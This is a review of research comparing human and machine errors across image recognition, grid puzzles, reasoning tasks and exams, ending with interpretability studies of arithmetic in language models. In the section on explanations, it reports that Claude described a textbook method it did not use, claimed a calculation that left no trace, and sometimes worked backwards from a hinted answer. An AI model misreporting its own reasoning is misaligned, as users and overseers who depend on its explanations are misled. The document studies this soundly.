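Observed agreement is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share on which two unrelated observers with the same accuracies, *p*₁ and *p*₂, would agree by chance:

expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Suppose two observers each classify 80% of the images correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the images and both wrong on 4%, so the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they agree on 80% of the images, κ is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts, and a negative value means they tend to fail on different images.

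Correcting for chance agreement doesn't make κ independent of accuracy. Suppose that, out of 100 images, a person misclassifies 20 and a model misclassifies five. The person must miss at least 15 that the model gets right, so agreement cannot exceed 0.85. The agreement expected by chance is 0.77, so κ cannot exceed (0.85 − 0.77) ÷ (1 − 0.77), or about 0.35, even if the person also misses all five images the model misses.

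| Two observers, 100 images | Both right | Only the first right | Only the second right | Both wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80%, unrelated | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 80% and 80%, agreeing on 80 images | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.375 |
| 80% and 95%, unrelated | 76 | 4 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% and 95%, as alike as possible | 80 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 0.35 |

If one observer is always right, κ is 0 whatever the other does. The limit is less severe on harder images. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derived a general upper bound that depends only on *d*, the difference between the two accuracies:

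κ ≤ (1 − *d*)² ÷ (1 + *d*²)

If two observers' accuracies differ by 15 percentage points, κ can be at most 0.71. They can reach that value only if their accuracies are equally far above and below 50%, at 57.5% and 42.5%. At 95% and 80%, κ can be at most about 0.35.

### The first comparisons

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using silhouettes, line drawings and the images described earlier in which shape and texture conflict. People agreed with one another well beyond chance about which images were hard, and the networks agreed with one another even more. But κ between people and networks was close to zero on the line drawings and the images with conflicting shape and texture. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet did not make more human-like errors on the line drawings. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections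 that some researchers considered the best model of object recognition in the primate brain, behaved much like an ordinary ResNet-50.

A larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, blurred images and images with added noise. The people completed 85,120 trials in a laboratory, where they saw each image briefly and sorted it into one of 16 categories, as in the experiment on shape and texture. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets, but people's errors still matched other people's errors better than they matched the networks'. This is direct evidence against the parity form of the inference.

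The study also offered some support for the progress form. In many cases, networks trained on 10 to 1,000 times as many images had a higher κ with people. Training without labels made little difference. Networks trained in very different ways still tended to fail on the same images as one another.

### Unequal accuracy and biased answers

Qian and colleagues re-examined the line-drawing results and found that κ was low where people and networks differed widely in accuracy. They conclude that this difference accounts for at least part of the low agreement. It might also explain why networks trained on more data seemed more human-like. These networks handle altered images better, so their accuracy is closer to people's and the maximum possible κ is higher.

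Unequal accuracy is unlikely to fully explain a κ near zero, such as the one on the line drawings. On the silhouettes, for example, people averaged 75% accuracy and networks 54%, which would still allow a κ as high as 0.56. The maximum κ falls to zero only if one observer is always right or always wrong.

Qian and colleagues also questioned the finding that networks agree so closely with one another. To convert ImageNet labels into the 16 categories, the 2020 study averaged the probabilities of related labels, such as all the dog breeds. Geirhos and colleagues defended this conversion as optimal in 2021. But Qian and colleagues found that on line drawings it made networks strongly favour some categories over others. If every network labels too many images "bottle", they will all be right about most bottles and wrong about many other objects, which raises κ even if the bottles that are hard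 to recognise differ from network to network. When the researchers instead trained a classifier to convert each network's output into the categories, the networks no longer agreed unusually well.

Decision-variable correlation avoids much of this problem because it uses the evidence behind each answer instead of the answer alone. For a choice between cats and dogs, researchers find the direction in a network's activity that best separates the two, then score each image by how far it lies towards "cat" or "dog" along that direction. They do the same for recordings from a brain and correlate the two sets of scores within each category. Two observers who classify every image correctly have no errors to compare, but researchers can still use their scores to see whether they find the same cats more dog-like.

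Qian and colleagues applied this method to recordings from two monkeys that had viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. The correlation was 0.57 between the monkeys and averaged 0.29 between a monkey and each of 43 networks trained on ImageNet. Networks agreed with one another about as well as the monkeys did. The researchers found a similar pattern when they calculated κ on the same data, with 0.22 between the monkeys, 0.23 between networks and 0.13 between networks and monkeys. Dealing with the problems in the earlier comparison therefore removed the unusual agreement among networks, but not the difference between networks and brains.

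Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower decision-variable correlations with the monkeys (r = −0.70 across the 43 networks), and networks trained on larger datasets had an average decision-variable correlation of only 0.24. This counts against the progress form, but the evidence comes from only about 100 neurons in each of two animals. The monkeys also made no choices during the recordings. The scores came from a classifier that the researchers fitted to the neural activity, and a monkey's brain may use that activity differently.

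### Copying and uncertainty

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ by imagining that one observer sometimes copies whether the other is right or wrong. If the observers are equally accurate, κ is the probability of copying. In the first worked case above, where κ is 0.375, the second observer would copy the first on 37.5% of the images and independently be right on about 80% of the rest. They would then agree on 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.68 = 0.80 of the images, as required.

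If the person's and the model's accuracies differ, κ is the probability of copying multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch. Klein and colleagues show that this factor is 1 if the person is right half the time, so κ then equals the probability of copying for any model. They therefore recommend using images that people get right about half the time. A model's accuracy still limits how much it can copy. If it is correct on 80% of such images, it can copy at most 40% of the person's results, because copying more would lower its accuracy below 80%.

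Klein and colleagues also found that κ is very noisy. With 400 images, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, which is roughly the whole difference that the 2021 study found between people and machines. The 2020 study used only 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes, so the κ of any single pair of observers in those tests was very uncertain. Estimates of κ also tend to be too low when there are few images and accuracy is close to 0% or 100%.

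To test the 2021 study's conclusions, the researchers repeatedly resampled its responses and recalculated all the scores. People were still more consistent with one another than any model was with people. But every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the reported differences between models could be due to chance. A version of CLIP ranked first of the 52 models. Noisy Student was trained on 300 million images but ranked 43rd, so more training data did not guarantee a high rank.

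Klein and colleagues found the same problem in Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to brains and behaviour. CLIP again came first in error consistency, but any of the top ten models could have been second. They had to estimate these intervals because Brain-Score does not keep the models' individual responses.

They advise researchers to collect at least 1,000 trials from each observer, aim for an accuracy of around 75%, avoid accuracies above 90%, and report confidence intervals. The 75% target is a compromise, because 50% would make κ easier to interpret but people lose motivation when they fail too often.

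### New distortions for newer networks

Networks trained on billions of web images have probably seen many blurred and noisy pictures, so older tests that use blur and noise may no longer be out-of-distribution for them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. For example, one rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with small pieces of other images. Each distortion comes in five strengths.

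Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, much longer than in the earlier studies, and earned bonuses for accuracy. The best of 58 models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, and was far more accurate on three of the six. People still beat every model on the strongest version of a distortion that redraws the picture as broken vertical lines.

The models' κ with people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45 (the paper's main text gives 0 to 0.4). Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like, and that better performance may now indicate less human-like vision. Their accuracy results suggest that the models used information that people did not. At the highest strength, small pieces of other images covered about 92% of the object, yet some models did better than people, perhaps by using what remained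 of the background.

The κ values are weaker evidence for this conclusion. Only one person saw each image, so the study could not measure how well people agree with one another. A κ of 0.45 would be low if two people reached 0.8, but high if they reached only 0.5. Where the best models were far more accurate than people, the difference in accuracy also lowered κ.

### Images graded by human difficulty

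A distortion's technical settings do not show how much harder it makes an image to recognise. There is no obvious way to decide how much blur is equivalent to a given loss of contrast. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, solve this by grading distortions according to how far they reduce human accuracy. They first convert each accuracy *a* to a logit, ln(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)), which spreads out values near 100%. The score is then

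(mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on clear images) ÷ standard deviation on clear images

For example, suppose people average 90% accuracy on clear images, a logit of about 2.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. A distortion that reduces their accuracy to 50%, a logit of 0, scores about −7.3. More negative scores mean harder images.

Xu and colleagues applied this scale to 14 of the 17 image sets from the 2021 study. They used statistical clustering to divide the combinations of distortion and strength into four groups, which amount to clear, mildly distorted, severely distorted and unrecognisable. They left out the unrecognisable group when comparing models with people, because people were only guessing on those images and did not agree with one another.

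The researchers used error consistency together with misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers give the same wrong label to images they both get wrong. Both measures are forms of kappa. Suppose two observers both fail on 40 images and give the same wrong label for 16 of them, or 40%. If the labels they tend to choose would produce 10% agreement by chance, misclassification agreement is (0.4 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 0.33.

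The two measures can give quite different results. When Xu and colleagues reduced the contrast severely, people mostly recognised the same images but rarely gave the same wrong answer for the others. Mild distortions more often produced what the researchers call "false leads", where the altered image makes several people see the same wrong object. Under severe distortion, errors varied more from person to person.

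Xu and colleagues compared 31 models with people, dividing each model's average agreement with people by how much people agreed with each other. Under mild distortion, vision-language models and convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers. Under severe distortion, vision-language models and vision transformers were more human-like than convolutional networks. The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and vision transformers, but its abstract, ranking and statistical tests support the order given here. Vision transformers were often the most accurate on clear images but made the least human-like errors under mild distortion, so accuracy again did not predict human-like errors.

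No model came close to the overall agreement between people. But under mild distortion, several models approached the human level of misclassification agreement, so some images mislead people and networks in the same way.

The ranking is poor evidence about the effects of network design. Vision-language models differ from the others in both training data and design, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two. They also count EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the transformers. Their scale equalises difficulty for people but not for networks. Convolutional networks performed poorly on strongly blurred images, so their low κ there may partly reflect the difference in accuracy.

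### What would shared errors prove?

Different procedures can give identical answers, as the sorting methods Quicksort and Mergesort do. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann therefore treat similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared procedure.

Differences in difficulty between images can also produce agreement above chance. Suppose a test has 50 clear images and 50 badly blurred ones. Two observers each classify 90% of the clear images and 30% of the blurred ones correctly, and their errors are unrelated within each group, so κ is 0 for each group. Over the whole test, each observer is right 60% of the time, so expected agreement is 0.52. Observed agreement is 0.82 on the clear images and 0.58 on the blurred ones, an average of 0.70. This gives a κ of 0.375, the same as in the first worked case, although the observers share only the fact that blur makes recognition harder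 for both.

Geirhos and colleagues and Xu and colleagues reduce this effect by calculating κ separately for each strength of distortion. Li and colleagues seem to have pooled the strengths. If so, the effect may explain some of the agreement they found. Separating the strengths does not remove the effect completely, because some photographs are harder than others even without distortion. A small, half-hidden dog is difficult for almost any recognition system. The same caution applies to reasoning problems that both people and language models get wrong.

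If a network and a person give an image the same wrong label, that is better evidence that they use the same features than if they both just get it wrong. For example, if both call a blurred dog a sheep, the difficulty of the image alone does not explain why they chose the same label. Both probably responded to something sheep-like in the picture, perhaps the dog's outline or its woolly texture. To find out which, researchers would have to change one and see whether both answers change.

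Comparing errors by category instead of by image gives weaker evidence that networks and people fail on the same images. In *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025) compared which categories of CIFAR-10 photographs a network trained without labels confused and which ones 2,750 people confused. They report that the network's representations were well aligned with human recognition. But a network and a person could both often mistake cats for dogs and do so on entirely different photographs.

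If errors are partly random, two observers can use the same procedure and still have a κ near zero. For example, two people who recognised objects in exactly the same way, and went wrong only when their attention lapsed, would fail on different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann's conclusion that a κ of zero shows different procedures is too strong in that case. Networks should therefore be compared with the agreement between people, and they fall short of it in both the 2021 and 2026 comparisons. Random lapses cannot explain the whole difference, since people agreed with one another on the same images.

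Systematic differences in the kinds of error networks and people make are easier to interpret. Jiang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime*, asked convolutional networks and 113 people to estimate the ratio between two bars in a chart. People are known to do better when both bars start from the same baseline than when they start at different heights. The networks were more accurate than people under some conditions, but the position of the bars had little effect on their accuracy. Their errors depended mainly on how far the test values were from the training values.

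## Do language and reasoning models reach right answers, and wrong ones, as people do?

An image classifier gives only a label, so researchers have to infer from its errors which features it might have used. With a language model, they can also ask for the rule behind an answer and compare it with a person's rule, which lets them examine right answers as well as wrong ones. Many of these comparisons involve reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer.

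### Puzzles about coloured grids

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet built the puzzles on ideas he considered close to innate in people, such as objects, number and simple geometry, and hoped ARC would allow a fair comparison of general intelligence in people and machines.

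In a public competition in 2024, the best program solved about 54% of the hidden test puzzles. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 then solved 76% of a similar set with little computation and 88% with more, which Chollet called a breakthrough.

Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles based on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and took the human results from an earlier study. People saw the puzzles as pictures. The models received either pictures or text, with each colour written as a digit from 0 to 9. People and models both had to give the answer grid and the rule.

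### Right answers with unintended rules

The researchers called a rule intended if it used the concept the puzzle was about, unintended if it fitted all the example pairs in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit them.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to give the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to take the colours that occur least often, sort them by code number and choose the one with the second smallest number. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer. The two rules can agree by coincidence. If a row has three colours coded 2, 5 and 8, each appearing once, the middle colour is 5, which is also the second smallest number. If the row were 5, 2, 8, the middle colour would be 2, but Claude's rule would still give 5. The numbers are arbitrary labels that someone looking at the picture never sees.

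On the text puzzles, o3 scored the 77% mentioned earlier without outside tools. The table shows which rules accompanied right answers in the main comparison of rules, which used a version of the test where the models could also write and run Python code.

| Solver | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
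| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People, pictures | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. People gave incorrect rules nearly as often as o3 did, so most of the difference comes from unintended rules, which fit the examples but can fail on a new grid. When o3 got a puzzle wrong, it had stated an unintended rule 52% of the time.

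When the puzzles were shown as pictures, o3 solved only 29.2% of them, even with Python, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. When the puzzles were given as text, it stated the intended rule for about 57% of them, whether or not its answer was right. Switching from text to pictures therefore reduced its accuracy by 46 percentage points, but reduced how often it stated the intended rule by only 17.

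### Can researchers trust the stated rules?

The human figure is 7% if none of the rules that the researchers could not classify were unintended or incorrect. It rises to 8.9% if those rules are left out, and to 26%, almost the same as o3's, if all of them were unintended or incorrect. The last case is unlikely, because people can describe a good rule badly, but the true difference between people and o3 may be well below 20 percentage points. The earlier study also collected no rules from people who got a puzzle wrong.

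The difference might also come from the format. People given rows of digits might look for patterns in the digits too, and Beger and colleagues say that nobody has tested this. When o3 was given pictures, 30% of its right answers still came with an unintended or incorrect rule, but it could use Python to analyse the pictures and may have turned them back into numbers. Beger and colleagues reply that they are questioning whether high scores on the text version show human-like abstraction. That reply is sound, because the scores don't show this if the model used the digits, even if people would have done the same.

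Models, like people, may also state a rule other than the one they used. For every model, the researchers found that more than 90% of the stated rules would produce the answer grid given with them. This excludes many careless or invented explanations, but several rules can produce the same grid.

Another experiment avoids this doubt because it doesn't use stated rules. Beger and colleagues gave a later model, GPT-5.2, the original ARC puzzles with a symbol such as "?" or "&" in place of each digit. Its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The grids were otherwise identical, so some of the model's success depended on the usual digits. It may have used their numerical order, or its training may have included more puzzles in that format.

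A model's approach to the same puzzle can also vary between attempts. When the researchers gave three models the same 48 puzzles three times, each model's rules were in the same category all three times on only 54–56% of the puzzles.

### Wrong answers as short programs

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the rules behind wrong answers without asking anyone to state them. They started with a short program that solved a puzzle correctly. It was written in a small programming language with operations such as rotating a grid or finding its most common colour. They gave a language model this program and one wrong answer, and asked it to change up to eight lines so that the program would produce that answer. They ran each altered program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer, allowing up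 to two mismatched cells in all but the smallest grids.

The human answers came from a study of ARC with more than 1,700 participants. The researchers compared them with answers from two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, and ran GPT-OSS at low, medium and high reasoning effort. After excluding near misses and copied grids, they rebuilt about 49% of people's errors and 51–63% of the models'.

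In one puzzle, the least common shape should turn red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matched a program that turned the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third. Choosing the wrong property was the most common type of error for both people (45% of the rebuilt errors) and the models (43–64%).

People's errors also tended to correspond to simpler rules. On the half of the puzzles with human-written solutions, the programs for these errors were 19% shorter on average than the correct programs. Some of this difference came from the method, which could shorten a program but never lengthen it. When LeGris and colleagues applied the same procedure to right answers, it shortened those programs by 5%, so the other 14 percentage points reflect the errors themselves.

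The models also oversimplified, and did so more when they were less accurate. After the same correction, the programs for Qwen's errors were about 12% shorter, while those for GPT-OSS's errors were 19% shorter at high effort and 29% shorter at low effort. LeGris and colleagues compare this with satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on a good-enough option.

The researchers then trained classifiers to distinguish people's errors from the models' errors by which operations had changed in the programs. They measured success by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. GPT-OSS at low and medium effort was less accurate than people, and the classifiers scored 0.68–0.77 on its errors. Qwen and GPT-OSS at high effort were more accurate than people, and the classifiers scored 0.57–0.63 on their errors, which was not reliably above chance.

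This appears to support the progress form of the inference, but the method could hide differences. Every program had to be a small variation on the correct one, and the comparison left out errors for which no such variation was found. Rules more complicated than the correct one were especially hard to reconstruct. The more accurate models also provided fewer errors to compare, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

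The study by Beger and colleagues suggests that the rebuilt errors might be missing some rules that fit all the examples. Such rules came with more than half of o3's wrong answers in that study, but accounted for only 6.7% of Qwen's rebuilt errors and a smaller share at GPT-OSS's low setting. The two studies used different models and puzzles, which may explain part of the gap. But a rule about the order of colour codes is also very different from a program that finds the middle colour, so changing a few lines of that program may not produce it.

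LeGris and colleagues found a clearer difference between people and models in which puzzles were hard. Across 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and a model's was 0.30–0.34, compared with 0.49–0.82 between two model settings. Three of the four settings belonged to the same model, so the higher figures are weaker evidence of agreement between different models. The lower figures are hard to judge without knowing how closely two groups of people would agree.

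### Shared mistakes in everyday reasoning and logic

People and models make similar mistakes outside grid puzzles too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenes with a choice of two endings. In one scene, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly chose "colder". When the scene had stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% chose "colder".

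People averaged 71% correct, and Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers were most like theirs, averaged 61%. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, its results correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. The match was looser for individual questions, with a correlation of 0.40 in a set where only an irrelevant word changed, as with coffee and stew. People who answered a question wrongly tended to get it wrong again later in the session, so inattention does not explain most of their errors.

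Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely on matching familiar patterns. To test this in the models, they switched off attention heads, the separate units within the attention mechanism. Switching off the heads most sensitive to irrelevant words reduced the models' likeness to people more than switching off the heads sensitive to relations such as "north of". But it also reduced their accuracy more, so some of the lost likeness may reflect general damage. There is also no equivalent experiment in people.

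Some of the "errors" may be sensible readings of an odd story. Someone who hears about stew and then about a stove may assume that Ali means to heat the stew. A model trained on human writing could learn to make the same assumption through a different process.

The strongest models in this study, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, but their pattern of right and wrong answers matched people's less closely because they avoided many common human mistakes.

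Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the opposite trend in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*. They used a theory of human reasoning which holds that people keep several possibilities in mind and discard some too early when they learn something new. For example, suppose that one of these statements is true:

- Mary has an ace and another player has a king.
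- John has a queen and another player has a jack.

You then learn that Sally has a king. It does not follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally could have a king even if only the statement about John is true. But in an earlier experiment, 60% of people said it did follow. According to the theory, the king draws people's attention to the statement about Mary, and they disregard the one about John.

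The researchers generated 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy and gave them to 38 models. For each model they calculated

fallacy share = wrong answers that the theory predicts ÷ all wrong answers

Models that ranked higher in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, tended to have a higher fallacy share (rank correlation 0.36). They were no more accurate on these problems than lower-ranked models, and average accuracy across all models was only 41%. Reversing the order of the premises prevented many of the fallacies, and premise order can also change people's conclusions.

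The correlation of 0.36 is modest. No people answered these 383 problems, so "human-like" here means only that the theory predicts the error. The trend could also arise because weaker models misread the premises and make errors that no theory of reasoning would predict. As models get better at reading, those errors would disappear, and the predicted fallacies would make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

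These results are compatible with those of Studdiford and Lupyan, who compared accuracy on every question, whereas Richardson and colleagues looked only at the wrong answers. A strong model could make far fewer mistakes than people do, while a larger share of the mistakes it still made were ones that people also make.

### Questions that are hard for only one side

Examinations provide much larger samples of human errors. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) collected 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance examination, along with the published share of students who got each one wrong. This share accounted for 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy from problem to problem when they answered directly, and 18% when they reasoned at length. The students' error rates predicted the models' accuracy better than the examiners' own marks for difficulty did, but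 they left most of the variation unexplained.

Extended reasoning greatly raised the models' scores, but it also led three models to miss some easier problems that they had solved without it. This happened on 2.0% to 5.4% of the 204 problems that fewer than 60% of students got wrong.

Models with similar scores could also have improved on different problems. Longer reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures mainly on problems that students found hard, while it reduced Claude Sonnet 4's failures slightly more on the easy ones.

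The comparison is limited because many students chose from several options, while the models had to supply an answer. Gemini 3 Pro also solved 99.4% of the problems at its highest setting, which leaves about two errors to compare with the students' errors.

GPT-4o, an older model from 2024, far outscored people on a quiz but still tended to miss some questions that most people got right. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) gave it 3,968 Japanese quiz questions. It scored 95.0%, while players of a quiz app scored 41.6%. The totals are not a fair comparison, because players could press a buzzer before they had seen the whole question, but the errors can still be compared. One question asked for the portable light whose name comes from the ancient Greek for "torch". Two-thirds of players correctly answered "lantern", while GPT-4o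 often answered "torch".

GPT-4o got 3.4% of questions wrong when the answer had its own Wikipedia article and 12.7% when it had no entry at all. The players' accuracy was almost the same in both cases. Sugiura and colleagues attribute the difference in GPT-4o's error rates to its training on Wikipedia, though answers with an article may also be more common words in general.

A model's training can also affect tasks that require no factual knowledge. McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. In one test, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding steps were the same. People can use the meaning of a sentence to guess a missing letter, but they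 can also decode nonsense one letter at a time.

Tuck and Verma (2025) suggest a related explanation in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*. They suspect that models favour typical sequences of letters, though they did not test this. Their test was the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players make as many words as they can from seven letters. The rank correlation between how often people and models missed a word was between 0.28 and 0.42. About 91% of players found "data", some perhaps with the help of hints, but the models missed it 94% of the time. The models also tended to miss "papa" and "ammo". All three words are common, so they were certainly in the models' training data. The averages include several small models that found few words of any kind.

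### The same kinds of error on different puzzles

A list of error types doesn't show which puzzles each solver failed, so the caution about comparing image errors by category applies here too. A person and a model could each choose the wrong property in nine puzzles and leave out a step in eleven others, yet rarely fail on the same puzzle.

Something similar could happen if people and models both use a simpler rule when the full rule takes too much effort, but find different things difficult. On ConceptARC, Beger and colleagues found no significant correlation between how hard each concept was for people and how hard it was for models. The table shows four of the 16 concepts, with 30 test grids for each.

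| Concept | People | o3, text with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 61% | 80% |
| Above and below | 69% | 90% |
| Which shape is on top in a stack | 70% | 53% |
| Cleaning up stray cells | 89% | 47% |

A model that reads a grid as digits can count cells with a line of code but has to work out a shape from several rows of text, whereas a person sees the shape immediately but may lose count. Either could settle for a rule that fits only some of the examples. The person would tend to do this on the counting puzzles and the model on the cleaning-up puzzles, and a researcher would put both errors in the same category. Some of the difference may arise after the solver has found the rule, since a counting puzzle often needs only a small answer grid, while a cleaning-up puzzle requires reproducing most of a large one.

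Any solver that tries simple rules first and stops early will oversimplify, whatever features it uses, so oversimplifying is weak evidence that a model computes as people do. Consistent with this, LeGris and colleagues found that the same model oversimplified more when it used less reasoning effort.

Failing on different items does not prove that models and people use different procedures either. Two people who recall facts in the same way will miss different quiz questions if they have read different books, and a language model has been trained on far more text than either of them has read. Differences in knowledge are a weaker explanation for ConceptARC, where the puzzles need little knowledge beyond shapes, positions and numbers.

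## What is found when a network's own computation is examined?

A network's answers, errors and stated rules are only indirect evidence of how it reaches those answers. Researchers can also examine the computation itself, because they can record and change any number the network calculates, but working out what the numbers mean is hard.

### How researchers trace a computation

One common method, called probing, trains a small separate program to read some property of the input from a network's activity. Millière and Buckner explain that even if the program succeeds, the network may not use that information. If someone throws wooden letters into a pond, a sensitive instrument might detect the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. To show that a network uses information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes.

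In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single units in such models often seem to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute model that roughly reproduces Claude's activity with 30 million new units, few of which are active at once. They call these new units features, and many of them respond to one recognisable property, such as a mention of Texas.

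For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the answer. This gives a diagram of the substitute's computation, which may differ from Claude's. To test the diagram, they suppressed or added features in Claude itself and checked whether the answer changed as predicted.

The tracing method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even in these cases, the method captures only a small part of the network's computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that analysing a prompt of only tens of words takes a person a few hours. A traced example can therefore show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is.

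### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, it uses two main paths at the same time. On one path, features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Claude answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the Anthropic team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the right tens digit. This supports the idea of separate paths. The account isn't exact, though, because suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, but the same logic predicts 92.

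Claude gets the last digit, 5, from 6 and 9 much as if it were looking it up in a memorised table, and many people have memorised the same table. The rest of Claude's method differs from the one taught in school, which is to add the last digits, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Claude estimates the size of the sum without first working out the carry.

Claude also uses the 6-and-9 features outside arithmetic problems. In one test, it had to complete a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. The correct year is 1995 (1959 + 36), and the same features helped produce it. When the researchers replaced them with the features for 9 and 9, Claude wrote 1998.

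### Explanations that do not match the mechanism

The researchers asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced this conversation too and found the same parallel paths. They suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but separately developed its own way of adding during training. A model can therefore describe a human method while using another one, so the rules that models stated for the grid puzzles may not be the ones they used.

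Some of Claude's explanations match its internal computation. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote out its steps, and the researchers found features for the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. Finding no trace is weaker evidence, since the method misses much of what happens in the network. When the prompt hinted at an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

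People misreport their reasoning too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People were sometimes unaware of something that had influenced their response, or unaware of its influence. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often explain a response using their ideas of what would plausibly cause it, much as Claude seems to rely on textbook explanations. Psychologists have disputed how far this is true. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, describes a polarised debate between Nisbett and Wilson and Ericsson and Simon. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed.

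A false explanation therefore doesn't make Claude unlike a person. Not carrying the 1 doesn't either, because people add in several ways. To add 36 and 59, someone might add 60 to 36 and subtract 1, or guess "a bit over 90" and then work out the last digit, which is close to what Claude does. A fair comparison would require knowing how people add in their heads, and nobody can trace that in as much detail as Claude's computation.

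### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number partly by its position on a line and partly by its position on four circles. Counting once around a circle takes 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, depending on the circle. On a circle that repeats every *T* numbers, the number *a* has the coordinates

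cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)

A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase. The numbers 6, 16 and 26 lie directly above one another on the helix that repeats every 10 numbers.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the models add two numbers by adding their angles, much like turning the hand of a clock. The table shows this calculation for 36 + 59 on two of the circles.

| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Result |
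|---|---|---|---|---|
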